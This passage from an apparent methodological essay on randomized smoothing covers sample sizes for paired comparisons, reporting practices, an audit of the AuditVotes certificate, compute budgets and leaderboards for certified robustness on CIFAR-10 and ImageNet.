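The number of images needed depends on how often two networks disagree, meaning that exactly one of them certifies the correct class at the chosen radius. If d is the share of images on which they disagree and Δ is the difference in certified accuracy, a paired test needs about

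n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²))² / Δ²

images. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power).

Suppose two networks disagree on 10 percent of images and one leads by 3 points, so that the better network alone certifies 6.5 percent of the images and the other alone certifies 3.5 percent. With d = 0.10 and Δ = 0.03, the formula gives about 870 images. If each network were tested on its own random sample, with scores of 64 and 61 percent, the comparison would need about 4,100 images per network. At the same rate of disagreement, a paired test of a 1-point difference would need about 7,800 images, most of the CIFAR-10 test set. With 100 images, as in Hedayatnia and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the difference would have to be nearly 9 points to be detected as reliably.

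This calculation compares two particular networks. To compare two ways of training, researchers can resample both the seeds and the test images many times, with replacement, and recompute the difference each time. The middle 95 percent of the results gives an interval that reflects the variation from both seeds and images.

### What to publish

A paper that followed this design would report:

- certified accuracy at every radius, both for each noise level and as the best across levels;
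- the distribution of p_A at each noise level, as Sun and colleagues recommend;
- a paired interval for each difference and the spread across seeds;
- training computation with and without pretraining, and certification time separately.

One small file with a row for each test image and noise level could supply most of the accuracy results. Each row needs the image's number, the true class, the guessed class, the votes for that class and N. Readers can use these counts to recalculate the results for another α, and later authors can make a paired comparison with a copied baseline.

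Releasing the weights lets others check the certificate as well as the accuracy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audits AuditVotes, a method that filters out some noisy copies before counting the votes. The paper recertified the released CIFAR-10 network on the full test set, using the published sample sizes. The predicted labels were correct for 76.0 percent of images with the filter and 78.7 percent without it.

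The audit of AuditVotes also found a mismatch in the proof. The radius formula uses the winning class's share of the votes that remain after filtering, but the proof applies to its share of all noisy copies. If the filter keeps 80 percent of the copies and 90 percent of those go to the winning class, these shares are 0.90 and 0.72. The usual formula would then give radii of 1.28σ and 0.58σ. The AuditVotes repository had no license, so the auditors did not redistribute its code or weights. Authors who want others to check their work should include a license.

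### What the experiment would cost

Published timings for a ResNet-110 give an estimate of the computing time required. Vaishnavi and colleagues' figures imply about 91 seconds per CIFAR-10 epoch for ordinary training, and adding noise takes almost no extra time. Lin and colleagues' figure for certification is 9.8 seconds per image. The two groups may have used different hardware, so the totals below are approximate.

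| Part of the experiment | Full version | GPU-hours | Reduced version | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20 runs | 1,170 | 2 runs | 40 |
| Training from the three starts | 180 runs | 3,610 | 18 runs | 240 |
| Mixed training | 15 runs | 930 | 3 runs | 70 |
| Tuning | 96 runs | 360 | 16 runs | 60 |
| Certification | 195 networks, 10,000 images each | 5,310 | 21 networks, 1,000 images each | 60 |
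| Total | | 11,380 | | 470 |

The full version, which certifies each network only at the noise level used in training, would take about a month on 16 GPUs. Using a diffusion denoiser and ViT would take far more compute. Sun and colleagues needed 14.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one RTX 4090, using only 10,000 noisy copies per image. At that speed, certifying 195 such classifiers with 100,000 copies would take about 76,000 GPU-hours.

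A small laboratory could run the reduced version in 20 days on one GPU, or five days on four. It uses only σ = 0.25, three seeds, four tuning trials per arm and 30 epochs of pretraining. Training from each starting point lasts either 150 or 900 epochs, and the longer schedule again takes roughly as much computation as pretraining plus the standard schedule.

The reduced version gives no information about radii above 0.95, where many published gains lie. Two schedule lengths can show whether the from-scratch network is still improving, but not where it levels off. Each pretrained start comes from a single pretraining run, so the spread across seeds leaves out the variation between pretraining runs. The 1,000 images are enough to detect the 3-point difference in the example above, but not a 1-point difference.

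### Two objections

Training pretrained and randomly initialized networks for the same number of epochs may handicap one side. Fifteen epochs are too few for a randomly initialized network, while 2,400 may cause a pretrained network to lose useful features. The experiment therefore tests each initialization at every training length. Researchers can also compare each initialization at its own best training length, chosen on the validation images.

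The compute needed to train a large network from scratch, another objection to comparing it with its pretrained version, is less of a problem for CIFAR-10 than it seems. At the speed at which Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their ViT, training it from random weights would take about 10 GPU-hours for 150 epochs and about 160 for 2,400.

The objection is much stronger for ImageNet. Training for 90 epochs on the full training set would take roughly 25,000 GPU-hours at the speed at which Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BEiT classifier. Researchers could instead repeat the comparison with several smaller networks and see whether the gap grows or shrinks with size, though extrapolating to the large network would remain uncertain.

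### What a user needs to know

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make deployed models secure. One reason they give is that papers rarely provide enough information for practitioners to choose between methods. They ask researchers to compare memory and other resources, computing time, and how much of the work can run in parallel.

Comparing only total computation can make randomized smoothing look less practical than it is. The noisy copies of an input are independent, so a user can spread them over many GPUs, each with only enough memory to run the model. Interval bound propagation, a deterministic method that tracks the range of values in each layer, usually needs a single pass but much more memory. Which method is more practical therefore depends on the user's hardware.

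Average times can also be misleading. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, Multiscale took 20.21 seconds per image on average and dual smoothing took 22.58. But Multiscale takes 42.21 seconds on images that need three rounds, while dual smoothing takes the same time for every image. A user with a limit of 30 seconds per image would have to choose dual smoothing, despite its higher average.

Certified accuracy also does not distinguish between the ways a system can fail. If a system correctly certifies 60 percent of images at radius 0.5, the other 40 percent may include abstentions, certified radii below 0.5, and wrong classes certified at that radius. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate can apply to a wrong prediction, and that it does not show whether someone has already altered the image.

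The concern about altered images is weaker when the attacker's limit is known. If an attacker can change an image by at most ε, and the system certifies the received image at a radius larger than ε, the original must have the same predicted class, although that prediction may be wrong. Authors should report how many certified predictions are wrong at each radius, which they can calculate from the same certification run.

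Cullen and colleagues also doubt that results on standard datasets transfer reliably to other uses. A user should certify the best few candidates on images from the intended application and check what the radius means for those images. A radius of 2 may be smaller than the distance between any two images in one dataset but large enough to include many different images in another.

### Leaderboards and shared protocols

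Shared evaluations already exist for deterministic certificates. Cullen and colleagues point to VNN-COMP, a competition that compares verification methods using a common codebase and prescribed computing environments, but it excludes randomized smoothing. *CTBench*, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, covers only deterministic training.

One public leaderboard includes randomized smoothing, but it ranks results as papers reported them. For CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, it lists SmoothAdv with pretraining and unlabeled data first, ahead of Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT. Its figure for noise augmentation was read off a published graph. The leaderboard requires a failure probability of at most 0.001 and sometimes notes extra data, but it has no columns for certification budget, number of test images or network size. The same project compared several smoothing methods on the same ResNet-110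 architecture with common certification settings, but each method kept the training settings from its original paper.

A leaderboard for defenses tested with attacks is a better example to follow because its library gives access to more than 80 trained networks. The organizers of a smoothing leaderboard could require both weights and vote counts, then recertify each network on 500 images chosen after submission.
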